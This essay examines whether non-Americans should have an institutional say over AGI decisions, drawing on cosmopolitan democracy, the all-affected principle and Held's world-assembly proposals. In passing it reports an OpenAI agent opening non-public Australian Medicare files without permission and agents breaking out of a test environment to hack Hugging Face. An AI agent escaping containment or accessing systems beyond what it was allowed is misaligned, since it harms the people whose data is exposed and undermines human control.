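# Cosmopolitan democracy, a world parliament and the governance of AGI

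## Who decides about AGI now, and what say non-Americans have

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, with some based on the economic value of the work a system can do and others on how well it learns new tasks. Several large American technology companies say they aim to build AGI, and the systems they build along the way already affect people in other countries, who have no vote in the United States.

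Cosmopolitan democracy is one response to that mismatch. Its supporters hold that people should govern themselves as citizens of the world, through institutions above the state, as well as through their own states. Some campaign for a parliamentary assembly at the United Nations (UN), made up at first of parliamentarians and later of directly elected members. A few writers have proposed an elected assembly for AI. To judge these proposals, readers need to know who makes decisions about AGI now and what say outsiders have in them.

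### The companies and the White House

Companies make most of the decisions that matter. A company decides whether to train a more capable model, that is, to run the long and costly computation that gives a model its abilities. It decides whether to release the model and which customers may use its more dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. It can also decide to pause. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that the company was pacing its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model at all. He presented this as the company's own policy.

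The United States government could overrule the companies by law, but for now it chooses not to. On 29 September President Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology and described its development as a race with China that has no second place. Chinese companies build advanced models too, and a Kenyan or a Brazilian has no more say over those than over American ones. Non-Americans do not all have the same influence, however. In September 2026 China's government agreed directly with Washington on a channel for handling AI incidents, access that few other states could bargain for.

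AI companies' decisions have already had effects abroad. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) had accessed a government health statistics database. Australian voters had no say in the decision to build or run that agent.

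The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of six American companies, is an example of rules made without foreigners. Five of the companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, build advanced models, and the sixth, Nvidia, designs the chips used to train them. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so the accord's title does not refer to systems beyond AGI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term where the law allows and to propose an official definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

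The signatories committed themselves to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
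3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives the reports.

None of this is law. The government appoints no auditor and prescribes no common testing method, as Business Standard notes, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

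The accord mentions foreigners only as beneficiaries. In the passages that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces, the signatories say they want a positive future "for the American people and the world". None of the accord's four layers gives a foreign government or an international body a role. The companies hire the auditors, and the reports go to the companies' own boards. Even the accord's American critics mostly argued in national terms. Robin Jia, a computer scientist whom Rugaber and colleagues interviewed, wanted the laboratories' intentions to match the interest of the American public, and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society spoke of harms to Americans.

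Americans did not vote on the accord, and Congress did not enact it, but Americans have more influence than everyone else over what happens next. They elect the Congress that could turn the four layers into law, which the signatories themselves thought might make sense over time. They can also oppose data centres locally. After Republican and Democratic communities opposed new ones, Trump said that the executives had agreed to give local schools more money or take steps to reduce energy costs. He suggested that if the opposition continued, the data centres would have to go overseas or elsewhere. The overseas communities that might then receive them had no representative at the White House lunch.

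Other governments can regulate or ban an AI product within their own territory, and a company that wants customers there has to comply. Among the large markets, the European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI. Such laws have little effect on whether a company trains a model in the United States, or on an agent that accesses foreign computers from an American server. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, said at a summit in July 2026 that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the present political climate. That leaves national frameworks applied globally and company policies that reach users wherever they live.

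### Four grades of institutional voice

Institutional voice is a standing, rule-based way to influence a decision. "Standing" means that the influence doesn't depend on someone's continued goodwill, and "rule-based" means that a known procedure settles who may take part. A prime minister who telephones Altman after an incident has influence, perhaps a lot, but no institutional voice. Villagers have institutional voice if their village may object to planning applications, even if the council usually rejects the objections.

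The village's kind of voice is weak, and it helps to grade the kinds by strength.

| Grade | What people have | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Being heard | A right to put their view to a body, which may ignore it | A written reply to a public consultation |
| Being represented | Someone who sits in the body and speaks for them | A delegate on an advisory council |
| Having a vote | A vote, cast by them or their representative, on a decision that remains advice | A consultative assembly passing a recommendation |
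| Having a vote that binds | A vote whose result the decision-makers must obey | A parliament passing a law |

A grade means little unless it specifies which decision it concerns. People might have a full vote on a world body's recommendations, but if nobody who trains or releases models is required to read those recommendations, the vote gives people almost no say over AGI.

### Where the United Nations stands on that scale

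The UN has two new bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both grew out of *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by an expert advisory body to the UN Secretary-General. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes this origin and presents the two bodies as a success. Hickok and her co-authors belong to an advocacy group that had itself proposed an international panel.

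The Scientific Panel's 40 members assess evidence on what AI does and the risks it poses. In July 2026 the panel warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act on it. Around the opening of the General Assembly in September, it described in detail how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such reports are useful to governments that have no laboratory of their own and would otherwise depend on the companies' accounts. But it is hard to say that the panel gives ordinary people a voice, because its members are there for their expertise, and reporting evidence accurately does not make them representatives of their countries' citizens.

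The Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, comes closer. One of its two chairs, Rein Tammsaar, said it drew more than 4,000 participants, over 1,500 written submissions and representatives from 170 countries (Donmez, 2026). Campaign groups and academics took part alongside governments. Those who made submissions were heard, and people whose governments attended were, in a loose sense, represented. But Tammsaar's figures measure turnout, which is weak evidence of influence. No company has to answer a submission before it trains its next model. Secretary-General António Guterres also said in Geneva that the Dialogue covers only civilian AI, although the same models and chips have reached the battlefield.

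How well a government represents its people also depends on what sort of government it is. A delegate may speak for a ministry that few of the country's people chose, or for a majority that has no interest in a minority's objections. Cosmopolitan democrats are therefore seldom content with an intergovernmental body, whose members are states represented by their governments. They want people to have their own representatives in it.

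A third initiative, the AI for Good Global Commission, shows how easily those who already have power can fill a new forum. The UN launched it in July 2026 to widen access to AI and build trust in it. According to Stokel-Walker, its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese firm ZTE, but no civil society groups or academics. The American and Chinese governments are also absent. The exclusion of civil society groups matters because they are the most likely to hear from people whom AI has harmed.

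Some non-Americans have more say in technical standard-setting. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, and a state-backed Chinese academy leads the work of turning it into a system of tests. Whoever writes the tests has some influence over what counts as a safe model. But ITU standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and seats in the standards process go to governments, companies and engineers.

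Member states can vote in the UN's older organs. Each of the 193 has one vote in the General Assembly, though its resolutions on matters like AI are recommendations. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in the general debate of September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States is one of five members with a veto. At the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI, also in September 2026, the White House science adviser warned against any drift toward global governance.

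Individual citizens have no vote in any of these bodies and do not elect anyone who does. Someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI's rules instead of "a performative seat at the table". She answered that the UN is the sum of its 193 member states and that agreement among them is almost impossible. She took for granted that states are the ones who must agree.

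### Moral and institutional cosmopolitanism

Cosmopolitan democrats question that assumption because of two beliefs that are easily confused. One is moral cosmopolitanism, the view that every person counts equally, wherever they live. The other is institutional cosmopolitanism, the view that there should be institutions above states.

A person can accept moral cosmopolitanism and reject institutional cosmopolitanism. If the White House and the six companies acted on the moral view, they would weigh harm to an Australian patient exactly as they weigh harm to an American one, and delay a release if the total harm were too great. They could do this without giving Australians any part in the decision. Someone might add that a world institution would serve the patient worse, because it would be slow or because undemocratic governments would capture it. On this view, the remedy for American neglect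 of foreigners is for American decision-makers to care more about them, or for American law to protect them better.

Institutional cosmopolitans doubt that conscience is enough. People who decide on behalf of others often misjudge what those others want and need to be open to correction by them. Their goodwill may also run out when acting on it could lose them an election or help a competitor, and foreigners cannot vote out an official who forgets them. This is a strong argument, but it rests on an observation about how people with power behave and does not follow from equal moral worth alone. Most cosmopolitan democrats link equal moral worth to political institutions through the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. That principle needs its own defence.

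Someone can also want institutions above states without believing that all people count equally. The Security Council has authority over states in some matters, but it gives five of them permanent seats and vetoes regardless of their population. Cosmopolitan democracy holds that there should be institutions above states and that all people count equally. It also calls for elections, so that people take part as citizens of the world and not only through their governments.

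### What would count as a workable route

The question is whether this combination gives non-Americans a workable route to an institutional say over AGI or only an aspirational standard. A route is workable if identifiable actors have the power and a reason to take each step, and if it gives non-Americans that say while decisions about AGI are still open. An aspirational standard is an ideal for judging and ranking existing arrangements, even if nobody can achieve it soon.

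A plan that begins with "the states of the world agree" does not count as a route unless it identifies which states would move first and why. If a step needs American consent, the plan has to include a reason for an American president or Congress to grant it. A route must also give non-Americans a say in the decisions described above, to train, release, restrict or pause, because a forum for discussing AI in general would leave those decisions where they are now. A modest say could be enough. An assembly with a right to question the companies before a release would be a real improvement on the present position, even if it could not bind them.

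The condition about time may be the hardest to meet. The six companies gave themselves about three months from signing the accord to hire their auditors, while the Global Dialogue doesn't meet again until 2027, in New York, and makes no decisions about training or release.

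## Does being affected by AGI give people a right to a say?

The case for giving non-Americans a say over AGI has four steps:

1. Decisions about AGI affect the basic interests of people outside the United States, including their interest in staying alive.
2. People have a right to a say in decisions that affect their basic interests.
3. American elections, through which voters could control those decisions, give foreigners no say.
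4. So there should be new institutions in which foreigners can have one.

Foreigners have no vote in American elections, and most of the philosophical argument is about whether they have a right to a say. Democratic theorists have proposed several principles to justify such a right. These principles have the same implications for some decisions but not for others, as two decisions that an AI company might face illustrate.

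### A training run and a data centre

Suppose a company is about to start a training run with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone on Earth. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true risk and some researchers would put it close to zero. With about 345 million Americans in a world of about 8.23 billion people, the expected deaths would be about 345,000 Americans and 8.23 million people worldwide. Expected deaths are the average toll if the world could take the same gamble many times.

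| | Population | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 345 million | 345,000 |
| Rest of the world | 7.885 billion | about 7.9 million |
| World | 8.23 billion | about 8.2 million |

Although any single run would kill either everyone or no one, about 96% of the expected deaths are outside the United States. Each American faces the same one-in-a-thousand chance of dying as each Indian or Nigerian, but only the American can vote for a Congress that could forbid the run.

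A lower probability weakens the claim but doesn't change the proportion of expected deaths outside the United States. At one in a million, the expected toll is about 8,200 deaths, still 96% of them abroad. Someone who thinks the chance is zero can dismiss the example, but would still have to address milder effects on foreigners, such as lost jobs or attacks on their computers.

The company might carry out the run in a data centre in one of two Texas towns. The choice between them matters a good deal to the people who live there, since one town will get the noise, the jobs and perhaps higher electricity bills, but it makes almost no difference to someone in Nairobi. A good principle should give the person in Nairobi a claim over the training run without giving her a vote on Texan planning applications.

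### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle holds that people affected by a decision are owed a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of the Roman emperor Justinian that what touches all alike needs the approval of all. Many scholars credit the modern version to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions "should have the right to participate in that government". Dahl doubted that anyone would find a better general principle of inclusion, but its consequences troubled him. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because American politics affected his country so profoundly.

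Fung and Gray add a case that is closer to a training run. In Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Fung and Gray ask readers to suppose that the United States is well governed and that its people fully support him. The countries harmed would still have no democratic way to object, and in the novel they send spies and soldiers instead. A training run could also be a private project with domestic permission and worldwide effects, but it may harm nobody, whereas the sulphur certainly changes the weather.

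That uncertainty leads to the best-known logical problem with the principle, which is that someone has to settle who counts as affected before anyone can apply it. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. If only Americans vote on the training run and they approve it, they expose 8.23 billion people to the risk. If the whole world votes and rejects it, nobody faces the risk, and it can look afterwards as if foreigners had no stake and should not have voted.

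Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom the decision could possibly affect, whichever option wins. Almost any government could decide something that affects almost anyone, so he concluded that the principle requires "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, quotes that line to resist it. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one and infers that the principle can then no longer draw boundaries between democratic units, which is what theorists wanted it for. This matters less for the training run, because a danger to everybody needs no boundary, than for the data centre, where Goodin's reading probably does give the woman in Nairobi a vote on the planning application.

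Fung thinks Goodin was too quick to reject the idea that the people a decision actually affects should have a say in it. He imagines two neighbouring towns, A and B, each governed by its own residents. As long as A's decisions do no harm in B, the boundary between them is fine. If A starts building power plants that send toxins into B, the people of B gain a claim to influence A's decisions. On this view, circularity is not a fatal objection, because nobody has to fix the electorate once and for all and people can correct the boundaries as the effects change.

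However, this correction comes after the harm has begun. B's residents can complain about the first power plant and gain a say over the next, but people who died because of a training run could not. Goodin's test of possible effects therefore seems better for irreversible harms, and it would be reasonable to use Fung's test elsewhere.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought too many people would be included under the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If four men propose to one woman, he wrote, her decision importantly affects all five lives, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Fung answers by limiting the principle to organisations, such as governments and companies. He argues that a person should be able to influence an organisation if, and only if, its decisions regularly or deeply affect that person's important interests.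 This version excludes decisions about marriage but still covers OpenAI.

The limit looks a little arbitrary, though. A libertarian could say that a company running calculations on its own computers is exercising its rights just as the woman is. A better reply to Nozick is that the rejected suitors lose only a hope to which they had no right, whereas someone who dies in a failed training run loses a life to which she did have a right. By the same reasoning, a rival company that loses customers when OpenAI releases a better model has no claim to a say. But anyone who replies this way concedes something to the critics, because people's claim to a say then depends partly on which interests they have a right to, and not just on whether a decision affects them.

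### The all-subjected principle

Some democrats prefer a narrower test. Under the all-subjected principle, people are entitled to a say in a decision if it rules or coerces them. This fits an old view that citizens get a vote because the state commands them and may use force if they disobey.

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), the political theorist Arash Abizadeh shows how far even this narrower test can reach. The argument starts from personal autonomy, which requires the mental capacity to form plans, an adequate range of worthwhile options, and independence from another's will. Coercion always damages independence, even when a master leaves a slave plenty of good options. Whoever exercises coercive power therefore owes a justification to the people under it, and Abizadeh holds that in a democracy this means letting them take part in deciding how that power works. Laws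 made by an enlightened autocrat would lack democratic legitimacy even if everyone had good reason to accept them.

Abizadeh then applies the argument to borders. Guards, fences and deportations coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners must have a part in deciding how a state controls its border, or in deciding to leave the matter to that state. He rejects the reply that a people has the right to control its own membership, arguing that no people can settle by vote who belongs to it, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. He concludes that the demos, the body of people entitled to rule themselves together, is "in principle unbounded". David Miller, a political philosopher who defends national self-government, disputes this account of coercion and autonomy, and Abizadeh (2010) replies to him in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*.

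The all-subjected principle gives foreigners a stronger claim to a say over borders than over AGI. A border guard orders a migrant to turn back and can use force. OpenAI gives no orders to people in Kenya, and although a training run might kill them, it is not a threat meant to change what they do. American AI laws are addressed to companies and people under American jurisdiction. On a strict reading of the principle, then, most non-Americans have no claim to a say in the decision to train.

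People abroad would acquire a right to a say if a company or government used AGI to dictate terms to them, for example by threatening to disable their country's computer networks. The kind master in Abizadeh's argument would then be relevant, because even people who lived well under the system's owner would depend on the owner's will. By then, however, the decisions to build the system would already have been made.

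Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties even in the best version of the all-subjected principle. They suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it in any case. That seems right for AGI. Coercion and exposure to a lethal risk are both grave ways of affecting people, and it would be odd if only coercion gave them a claim to a say.

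### Power in proportion to stakes

A third approach directly addresses the contrast between the training run and the data centre. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes", so people with no stake get no power. A person's stake is how much the decision affects her interests, and strong feelings alone do not give her one. Equal votes are a special case, suitable for general elections because citizens have roughly equal stakes in them.

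For a choice between two options, *x* and *y*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose giving person *i* a voting weight of

*w*ᵢ = | *f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*)) |

Here *I*ᵢ measures how well the person's interests fare under each option. The function *f* can rise more and more slowly, so that a loss counts for more when it falls on someone already badly off. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so the weight measures how much the choice matters to the person, regardless of which option is better for her. If everyone votes for the option that better serves their own interests, the side with more total weight has more to gain, so the weighted vote always selects the option with the higher total of *f*(*I*) across the population.

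In the case of the training run, suppose for simplicity that everyone's losses count equally, that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that all the benefits go to Americans. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death is then an expected loss of about two weeks of life, so each of the 7.885 billion people elsewhere votes against the run with a weight of two weeks. For the 345 million Americans to outvote them, each would need a net gain about 23 times as large, worth roughly eleven months of life. If only Americans voted, any net gain would be enough.

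The benefits might well spread abroad, so many non-Americans could favour the training run. A woman whose illness a better model might help to cure has a large stake and may want the company to go ahead. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow for this, since people often know roughly how much a decision matters to others without knowing which option those others would choose, and a vote is needed to find out.

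Their method also measures a person's stake in a choice between two particular options, so the same person gets one weight on which town should host the site and another on whether to train at all. If the alternative to a Texan site were a site in Brazil, Brazilians living near it would have a stake too, but the woman in Nairobi still would not.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that technical knowledge is no reason to give someone extra formal power, because knowing how something works does not entitle anyone to speak for other people's interests. On this view, AI researchers may persuade voters with good reasons, but their knowledge does not justify leaving the decision to them.

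The approach is hard to apply exactly, as its proponents admit. For AGI the hardest part is that the stakes depend on a probability that experts disagree about. A company that puts the risk at zero will conclude that its own shareholders and customers have most at stake, while a researcher who puts it at 10% will conclude that everyone has an enormous stake, so whoever chooses the estimate largely chooses the weights. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss a rule that avoids this problem by giving everyone the same total voting power and letting them decide how to spread it over different issues. Texans could use theirs on the data centre, and people who feared the training run could save theirs for it. For a danger that falls on everyone alike, one vote each is a good approximation and requires no measurement of stakes.

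### Whether affected people need votes

Even if foreigners' interests count fully, that may not mean foreigners should vote. Several philosophers hold that decision-makers owe affected people consideration, or respect for their rights, but not necessarily a vote. According to Fung and Gray's summary, Laura Valentini thinks that political decisions should take affected interests into account almost everywhere, but that being affected does not settle who is entitled to decide. Joseph Carens argues that the most important questions about immigration are about what should be decided, and that who takes part in the decisions is secondary.

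Anna Stilz adds that votes can be a poor protection. Navajo people in the United States, for example, may be too few to defend their interests at the polls. Even with the mutual trust that majority rule may require, a global electorate might lack the information and shared media that people need to use their votes well. Stilz also worries about self-determination, because a group no longer governs itself if outsiders who do not share its values gain influence over its decisions.

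The point about self-determination is much stronger for American schools than for a training run that might kill foreigners. A group's right to run its own affairs does not obviously extend to risking the lives of people outside it. The claim that consideration is enough is harder to answer, but part of the answer is how organisations treat people who have no power over them. Fung describes research by Hans Peter Schmitz and colleagues, who asked the leaders of international charities about their accountability. The leaders thought they ought to answer to the people they served, among others, but said that in practice they answered mainly to donors and board members. AI companies have weaker reasons to look after foreigners than charities have to look after the people they exist to help.

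Fung and Gray also report that the Gates Foundation gave about $100 million for AIDS treatment and care in Botswana, and deaths from AIDS fell significantly. Over the same period, infant mortality rose and maternal deaths increased sharply. Some critics argue that the foundation's higher wages had drawn doctors and nurses away from primary care. The evidence that the grants caused those deaths is disputed, but the people who bore the consequences certainly had little influence over how the foundation spent its money. Although the foundation meant well, it lacked information that they would have given it.

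The rest of the answer depends on the kind of question a decision raises. Some acts are wrong whatever voters think, so people need rights against them. The training run could be one of these acts. If everyone has a right not to face a one-in-a-thousand chance of death for the sake of someone else's project, no majority, American or global, may approve the run, and a vote would give people less than they are owed.

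But people impose small risks on each other all the time, for example by driving, and a right against every risk would forbid most of ordinary life. There has to be a threshold, and it depends partly on how much people value the benefits. Reasonable people will disagree about that, and a list of rights cannot settle the disagreement. This is the strongest case for a vote, because someone has to choose how much danger the world will accept in return for faster medical research, and it is hard to see why 4% of the people exposed should choose for the rest.

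Valentini was living in Britain as a non-citizen when the country voted to leave the European Union, and the result greatly affected her. She concludes that she was entitled to some influence because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country, not merely because the result affected her. A similar argument could apply to AI. In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) hold that society as a whole produces the data on which companies train their models, and that communities should manage and own it collectively. On that basis, a Brazilian whose writing helped to train a model has a contributor's claim to a say over it. Contribution can strengthen a claim based on risk but cannot replace it, because people who never put anything online would have no claim as contributors, and a catastrophe caused by AGI would kill them too.

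### The Medicare files

These distinctions matter for an incident that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September.

Under the all-affected principle, Australians have a claim against OpenAI, but its strength depends on what the files held. Fung's version requires that an organisation affect people's important interests regularly or deeply. The effect on any one Australian was slight if the agent opened only statistics, but it was deep for any patients identified in the records it opened. Repeated incidents could also make the effect regular, and other OpenAI agents hacked the Hugging Face platform a month later.

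The all-subjected principle gives Australians little basis for claiming a say. The agent trespassed by entering a computer system without permission. OpenAI ignored Australia's authority, but it did not claim to rule anyone.

On the proportional approach, the answer depends on which decision is at issue. Australians had a particular stake in whether this agent opened these files, but their stake in how securely OpenAI should contain its agents in general is about the same as that of people in any other country whose hospitals and ministries are online. They would vote on that general question with everyone else and have no special vote of their own.

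A vote seems to be the wrong remedy for the intrusion itself. Opening a stranger's medical file would have been wrong even if a majority of the world's voters had approved it in advance. Australians can reasonably demand that the agent stay out and that, if it gets in, the company tell them promptly and repair any damage. Prompt notice comes first because people cannot seek redress for an intrusion they have not heard about, and Australia was not told for about three months.

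How much testing a company should do before it releases agents onto the internet is a different matter, because more testing means fewer intrusions but slower progress, and people will weigh these differently. Australians have a claim to take part in that decision. Mushkani and colleagues make the same distinction, separating rights to an explanation, or to contest what an AI system has decided, from a "power right" to help set its aims and the level of risk it may pose. Australians could have full rights to explanations and to contest decisions, and still have no say in the next agent's aims or risks.

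### From a claim to an institution

Even where foreigners have a strong claim to take part, the principles do not settle what kind of institution should give them a say. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that worldwide problems call for "some kind of world government". Abizadeh wants cosmopolitan democratic institutions, but these could hand decisions back to particular states after hearing from everyone. Fung rejects world government, partly because he thinks one is unlikely to be built and partly because a vote among billions gives each person almost no influence. He prefers overlapping memberships, in which people have some influence over each of the many organisations that affect them. For AGI, that would mean a say in a few companies and in the American agencies that oversee them.

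Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that most normative work on AI governance focuses on outcomes, identifying a harm and then looking for a rule to prevent it. They want more attention to procedure, especially to whether the affected public has had a say in the principles that guide AI governance. People could have this say directly, through open consultation, or indirectly, through representatives. The authors think this public influence is far from certain, given the prominent roles of multinational companies and private standard-setters.

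Tallberg and colleagues note that Google's guidelines and those of a European Union expert group both specify that AI should not reinforce biases. They suggest that democratic legitimacy may depend a great deal on which body adopts such a rule and what authority it has to do so. They also distinguish access to political power, which concerns who takes part, from its exercise, which calls for effectiveness, transparency and accountability. The delay over the Medicare files was a failure of transparency, and a company could correct it without giving any foreigner a seat.

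Their article sets out research questions and does not defend a particular institution. Its standard is modest, since an open consultation can count as a say. The UN's Global Dialogue, which takes written submissions, already partly meets it.

The principles that support giving foreigners a say don't by themselves show that new institutions are needed. Existing institutions could give foreigners some of that say. The companies that signed the White House accord could appoint foreign members to the board committees that oversee their safety controls. Congress could require companies to study a training run's effects abroad and to publish their answers to foreign objections. Fung and Gray count a duty to review such effects as a form of influence, though a weaker one than a vote. Either reform would probably be quicker than founding a world assembly, but Americans could undo it without asking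 anyone else.

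## What cosmopolitan democracy proposes

The British political theorist David Held developed the fullest account of institutions that could give people a say beyond their own state. In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995), he argued that democracy must extend beyond the state to keep working within it, and he described the laws, courts and assemblies this would require. He and the Italian scholar Daniele Archibugi called the project cosmopolitan democracy.

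### How states lose control of their own affairs

Held thinks the people who elect a government are no longer the same as the people who live with its decisions, although most democratic theory assumes they are. One country's decisions can harm people in another, and a government can lose the power to do what its own voters want.

Held (1997), in *Democracy and Globalization*, explains how governments lose that power. By the mid-1990s, currency traders were exchanging more than a trillion dollars a day, about 55 times the value of real trade, up from 11 times some fourteen years earlier. Traders could revalue an economy quickly, as they did Mexico's in January 1995, so governments of different parties drifted towards policies that traders would accept. Multinational companies could also move jobs to cheaper countries, and governments made policy with that possibility in mind, whether or not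 companies often did so.

AI companies may have similar leverage. A small country that regulates them strictly could lose a data centre or early access to a new model, and as its firms come to depend on such models, its parliament can demand less of the companies.

*Cosmopolitan Democracy and its Critics* (Archibugi, 2004) gives a clear example of how a democracy can harm outsiders. In 1996 France tested nuclear weapons at Mururoa, in the South Pacific. An elected government made the decision by its normal procedures, and French citizens received whatever security the tests brought. People in the region bore the environmental risks and had no vote. Archibugi thinks French opinion would have been quite different if the government had held the tests near Paris.

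If a dangerous training run went wrong, Americans would die too, so their fear for themselves gives foreigners some protection that South Pacific islanders did not have at Mururoa. A vote would protect foreigners better, because Americans might accept a risk in return for profits and military advantages that foreigners would not share.

### Rights and cosmopolitan law

Held bases his case for democracy on autonomy, people's ability to shape the conditions of their own lives. He adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. Held thinks they would insist on a minimum of political opportunity and of the means to meet their needs, because any of them might turn out to be poor or powerless.

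From this he derives seven clusters of rights, which Brock (2011), in *Global Governance*, lists as health, social, cultural, civic, economic, pacific and political. Pacific rights are rights to live in peace and under a lawful foreign policy. The right to vote belongs to the political cluster, and the other six are included because someone who is ill, uneducated or under attack cannot make much use of a vote.

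Held calls the law that would protect these rights "democratic public law", which becomes cosmopolitan when it applies across borders as well as within them. Ordinary international law mostly sets obligations between states, but Held's would also bind companies and any other organisation powerful enough to damage people's autonomy. Goldblatt, in *At the Limits of Political Possibility*, points out that Held defends political intervention in capitalist economies on democratic grounds rather than egalitarian ones. On this reasoning, the public may regulate OpenAI because the company's decisions can take away people's control over their lives, whether or not its owners are too rich.

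These rights would also protect people when a vote is the wrong remedy, as it is for the Medicare intrusion. If an AI agent had opened an Australian's medical record, that person could go to court without waiting for an election.

### Held's measures for the short and long term

Held's 1995 book contains a programme in two stages. In the short term he wanted:

- a reformed Security Council in which developing countries have a real voice;
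- a second chamber of the UN, which an international constitutional convention would design;
- stronger regional bodies, on the model of the European Union, and referendums that cross borders;
- compulsory jurisdiction for the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, and a new human rights court;
- a new agency to coordinate economic policy;
- an international military force that answers to the public.

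In the long term, a charter of rights and obligations would bind political and economic organisations. A global parliament would have a limited power to raise money, and a court would settle disputes about which level of government should handle an issue. States would gradually hand over their armed forces to regional and global bodies, with the eventual aim of disarmament.

In Held's (2003) *Cosmopolitanism*, the global assembly would pass framework laws, which set general rules and leave their application to lower levels, and could intervene directly when those levels failed to protect people in urgent need. Applied to AGI, a framework law might require companies to get an outside permit before starting any training run above some level of risk. National regulators would issue the permits, courts would hear appeals, and a referendum might settle how much risk the world would accept.

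Such an assembly would give non-Americans a binding vote. But Held wants "all democratic states and agencies" to form it, and China, whose companies build advanced models, is not a democracy. Without the Chinese, the assembly would lack about a sixth of humanity and have little influence over one of the main developers. Archibugi and Held later described a more inclusive body in *Cosmopolitan Democracy*, where they argue that people living under authoritarian governments are among those who would gain most from a world assembly, because nobody represents them now. The difficulty is then holding a free election in a country whose government does not allow one.

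Held expected support from European countries with liberal and social democratic traditions, American liberals who favour international law, developing countries, campaign groups such as Amnesty International and Oxfam, and businesses that want a more stable world economy. He gives each a reason to act but admits that their interests diverge, and he does not explain which of them would take the first step or how they would overcome American opposition. By 2011, Archibugi and Held acknowledged that governments had not adopted most of the proposals of the previous two decades, which is a good reason to doubt that Held's short-term measures could be achieved in the short term.

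### What Archibugi and Falk add

Archibugi's book *The Global Commonwealth of Citizens* (2008) relies less on a blueprint. He treats democracy as a process with no final form, which people can advance at five levels: local, national, interstate, regional and global. At each level, reformers should aim for less violence, more popular control and greater political equality. A city council that gives foreign residents a vote advances democracy, as does a government that submits its disputes to the International Court of Justice. Archibugi rejects the use of military force to spread democracy, because undemocratic means contradict a democratic end.

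He also wants citizens to take part in world politics "parallel to and independently from the governments of their own states", as he and Held put it. A Brazilian could then vote for a party that opposed her government's position on AI at the UN, and members from several countries could form a bloc for stricter limits on training runs.

Archibugi and Held think the assembly is unlikely to have powers in the short or medium term. They picture a deliberative forum that concentrates on a few pressing issues and sometimes recommends who should decide a question that crosses borders. For AGI, such a body could at first question companies publicly and pass recommendations, which falls short of the binding vote in Held's programme.

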